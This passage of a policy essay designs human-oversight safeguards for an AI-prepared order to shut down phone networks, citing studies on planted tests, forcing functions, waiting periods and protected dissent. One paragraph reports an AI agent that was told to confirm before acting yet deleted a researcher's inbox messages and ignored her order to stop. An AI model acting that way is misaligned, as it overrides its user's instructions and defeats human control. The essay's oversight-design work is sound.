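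It is less certain that planting targets makes people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments with seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. The only remedy that helped was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

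For the harbour panel, an inspector who does not answer to the president could send twelve invented requests a year, six with a serious flaw and six without. If the officials also receive one real request a month, they should refuse about a quarter of all requests. The inspector would give the release program the digital fingerprint of each invented request in advance, so that the program would never carry it out, even if all five officials approved it. After the vote, the inspector would tell the officials what they had missed.

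Six bad requests are too few to show that an official is careful. Someone who approves 39 per cent of bad requests has about a 5 per cent chance of refusing all six. But the test would soon expose an official who approves everything.

Planted requests could also teach officials to look for signs of a test instead of signs of danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. After a correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, 34 per cent showed a badly placed weapon or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise such images can score well and still miss a real weapon. *Individual differences* cites a report that baggage screeners missed up to 95 per cent of targets. That figure and the 88 per cent hit rate come from different tests, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that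 a good score on planted images shows how well screeners detect real threats.

The inspector can make tests harder to recognise by copying old requests and changing one important fact. The six sound requests help too, because an official who recognises a test still has to work out the right answer. Someone who phones the intelligence service about an invented attack may discover the test, but he will have made the kind of check the inspector wants. An official could still mistake a real attack for a drill, so the panel needs a firm rule that officials treat every request as real until the vote closes.

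### Tasks that a reflex cannot complete

An attacker who has stolen a password can send its owner hundreds of login requests, hoping that he will tap "approve" by accident or to make them stop. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, recommends number matching as a defence in its 2022 fact sheet *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*. The login screen displays a number, which the user must type into his phone to approve the request. In an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the owner can't approve the login by reflex. CISA considers this an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt stronger login methods.

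Typing the number shows that the user can see the login screen, which is all a login needs. But an official can copy "140 masts" from one box to another without understanding what he is approving. A better test is to ask him about an effect, such as when exchange 2 will come back on or which emergency service uses the listed radio bands.

The evidence that questions help is weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five work tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

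The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. Asking both kinds of question gave no clear benefit either. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful.

In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging correctly than the group with no questions. This may be a coding mistake, because the same analysis also shows the faulty drafts as easier to judge than the sound ones, the reverse of the raw results.

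An AI model wrote the assumption questions in that study. If the AI that prepared the harbour briefing also wrote the questions, the same error could affect both. The lawyer who argues against the order should therefore write them. The questions should also be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

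Officials should have to answer the questions only if they want to approve. Utah's warrant system makes refusing more work than approving. The harbour screen should make refusing less work by letting an official refuse at once and add reasons later.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, three quarters of which were right. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs delayed the suggestion, for example by making people wait for it or answer first.

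| When the AI was wrong | Saw its suggestion at once | Forcing design | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people did about as well with the forcing designs as with immediate suggestions.

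People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them. Those who liked and trusted a system more did worse on the questions where its AI was wrong, and people rated the forcing designs as more complex. A minister who finds a screen annoying may have the power to remove it, so the government should choose screens by their unsafe approval rate rather than by ministers' preferences.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures were least effective for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

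In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI helping them was 96 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

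In the last ten recordings, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52 per cent right in the end, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw it from the start. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the session, so they were abandoning correct answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. An AI that is always wrong is an unusual test, and the last recordings also came with mismatched pictures. Still, the study shows that forming an independent opinion helps little if people give it up as soon as a machine disagrees.

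A panel could let an official's first refusal stand until he writes down a new fact that changed his mind. "The network records show that the vote count has ended" would qualify, but "the AI is usually right" would not. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule.

### A waiting period

The harbour order already lapses if the approvals do not arrive in time. A waiting period would also stop it from taking effect too soon. The release program would hold the order for half an hour after the last necessary signature and cancel it if a withdrawal left too few approvals.

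The delay alone is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since forcing people to answer more slowly did not stop them from missing rare targets. But it gives new information time to arrive and lets officials who have not signed object, which the other three council members at Drift had no chance to do.

Designers can't leave it to the AI to wait for approval. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli also argues that the authorization an AI needs should depend on the harm it could do. It might reposition a sensor by itself but need a person's approval for a strike near civilians. He does not test this proposal.

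If silence counts as refusal, an enemy can block a legitimate order by cutting off three of the five officials. Each official therefore needs a deputy in another place, named before any order arrives.

### Officials who can afford to object

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It recommends planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, audits, and incentives that do not reward fast approval. It also recommends that people who benefit from an approval have no part in the decision.

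Their position paper does not test these measures on people supervising agents. Some of the measures have support from other fields, but two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One is to check whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other is whether an AI's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

Keeping beneficiaries out of the decision is easy to justify. If the justice minister is a candidate in the election whose results pass through exchange 2, she should hand her vote to a judge chosen in advance. The harder problem is that the president appointed most of the panel, and all of them may benefit from pleasing him.

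Rotation is less clearly useful. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that performance in reading mammograms mostly improved with time on the task, possibly because the readers set their own pace and cared about the result. Rotation would do little to reduce fatigue on a panel that meets only once or twice a month. It could still stop a requester from cultivating the same few people for years, but new members are easier to mislead. Replacing one official a year would be a reasonable compromise.

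Officials who object need a record of their objection as well as legal protection from dismissal. The screen could send each objection to the inspector, timestamped, before anyone knows how the order will turn out. CISA advises organisations to investigate denied login requests, because a denial may mean that someone has stolen a password. The inspector could treat a refused order the same way, as a possible sign that someone has tampered with the AI or stolen the president's key. Refusing would then look more like reporting a fault than like disloyalty.

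Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can use the data for other purposes. On this panel, a president who saw the test scores could replace the officials who catch planted flaws, so only the inspector and the official who was tested should see a score.

### The harbour order from request to release

Suppose the president signs the order at 14:00, and the AI turns it into a list of 140 masts, two exchanges and a set of radio bands. An independent briefing office and the opposing lawyer get the list and the evidence immediately, while engineers leave for the exchanges.

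At 15:00 the five officials receive both briefs, the relevant law and a list of when each site will come back on. Each also receives material the others do not.

| Official | Extra material and its source | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Original intercepts, from the intelligence service | Is an attack imminent? |
| Chief of staff | Reports from police and troops in the district | Would blocking the group's eleven known phones be enough? |
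| Head of the emergency services | Radio and phone needs, from the ambulance control room | Could people still get help? |
| Telecoms regulator | The engineers' report from the exchanges | Who else depends on these sites? |
| Justice minister | Advice from an independent lawyer, then the other officials' findings | Does the law permit this order? |

Each official answers a different question because, as Cymek notes, people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other. But if one of them answers badly, nobody may notice. The others could also outvote an official who gives a worrying answer, so if the head of the emergency services reports that ambulances would lose their radio, the justice minister cannot sign until the order changes or she explains in writing why it should go ahead.

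The justice minister and the head of the emergency services use tablets from one supplier, and the other three signers use tablets from another. Every tablet decodes the order from the data to be signed. Approval takes three signatures, including the justice minister's, so any group that can approve the order uses tablets from both suppliers. An attacker using a false screen, as at Bybit, would have to deceive signers on both types of tablet.

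By 15:40 each official records a first judgment without seeing the AI's recommendation or anyone else's view. They then share facts but not votes. From 16:15 they answer the questions about effects and cast their final votes, which stay hidden until 16:30. If the order has enough approvals, the half-hour hold begins, and the shutdown can start at 17:00.

The approvals expire at 17:30 if the shutdown has not started. Once it has started, the safeguards proposed for the standing permission apply, including renewal every four hours and the twelve-hour cap.

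The log records what each official's tablet displayed, both judgments, the written answers, the questions and objections, and who wrote each brief. The inspector keeps the log, so the ministry cannot edit it. It also includes reading times, but these are less informative than the written answers and are poor evidence of attention, as the experiment with the circuit-board robot suggested.

| Work | People | Hours each | Person-hours |
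|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing office | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Opposing lawyer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Officials | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Officials' advisers | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Inspector's review of the log | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **27.5** |

These hours are guesses. The planted requests have to go through the same steps as the real ones or the officials will recognise them, so twelve of each take 660 person-hours a year. If the inspector spends ten hours writing each planted request, the total is 780 hours, a little under half of one full-time job. That is a small amount of work for a power this dangerous, but a ministry with 400 requests a day would need 11,000 person-hours daily to put them all through these steps.

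The evidence for the different parts of the procedure varies widely. An incident shows what can happen without a measure, but it does not prove the measure would have worked.

| Element | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests with feedback | Experiment | Visual search, not official decisions |
| Hidden votes | Experiment | People often checked less after seeing a reliable colleague's answer |
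| Legal conditions and consequences on screen | Experiment | Volunteers approved fewer bad requests from an AI agent |
| First judgment before the AI's recommendation | Experiment, mixed | Helped with meals but not with heart sounds |
| Questions about effects and assumptions | Experiment, weak | No clear gain over asking nothing |
| Tablets from two suppliers | Incident | Bybit |
| Half-hour hold and expiry | Incident | Drift |
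| List of restoration times | Incident | Citibank |
| Engineers' visit | Incident | The school at Minab |
| A different question for each official | Argument | Inferred from research on loafing |
| First refusals that stand | Argument | Inferred from the heart-sound study |
| Briefing office, opposing lawyer and required legal signature | Argument | No direct test |
| Protected dissent, rotation and exclusion of beneficiaries | Argument | No direct test |

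Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some of its parts could interfere with each other. For example, an official who trusts the opposing lawyer to find every flaw may read less carefully. The inspector could check for this by planting some flaws in the AI's request, where the lawyer or the briefing office might catch them, and others in the finished briefs, where only the officials can.

### When three hours is too long

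Oktenli argues against slowing autonomous systems to human speed, because an adversary will not do the same. That is plainly right for incoming missiles. For a phone shutdown ahead of a possible attack by an armed group at 14:20, it depends on whether delay would do more harm than a bad order.

Suppose one order in 100 is bad, and a simple vote approves 60 per cent of bad orders while the full procedure approves 10 per cent. Suppose also that a three-hour delay does serious harm for one order in ten. If we ignore good orders that either method would refuse, the full procedure is worthwhile if a wrongful shutdown does more than 20 times as much harm as a delay in an emergency. A shutdown that hides a stolen election could easily do that much harm, but one that inconveniences a business district for an evening would not.

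The 30-minute urgent approval for a few masts reduces the harm caused by delay. Three officials could decide on it in ten minutes, and it could also cover the group's eleven phones. They could renew it by voting again while the full procedure runs, but not after that procedure ends, so the president could not make a shutdown permanent through repeated urgent approvals. If even ten minutes is too long, the government has to rely on a plan that the officials studied and approved before the attack.
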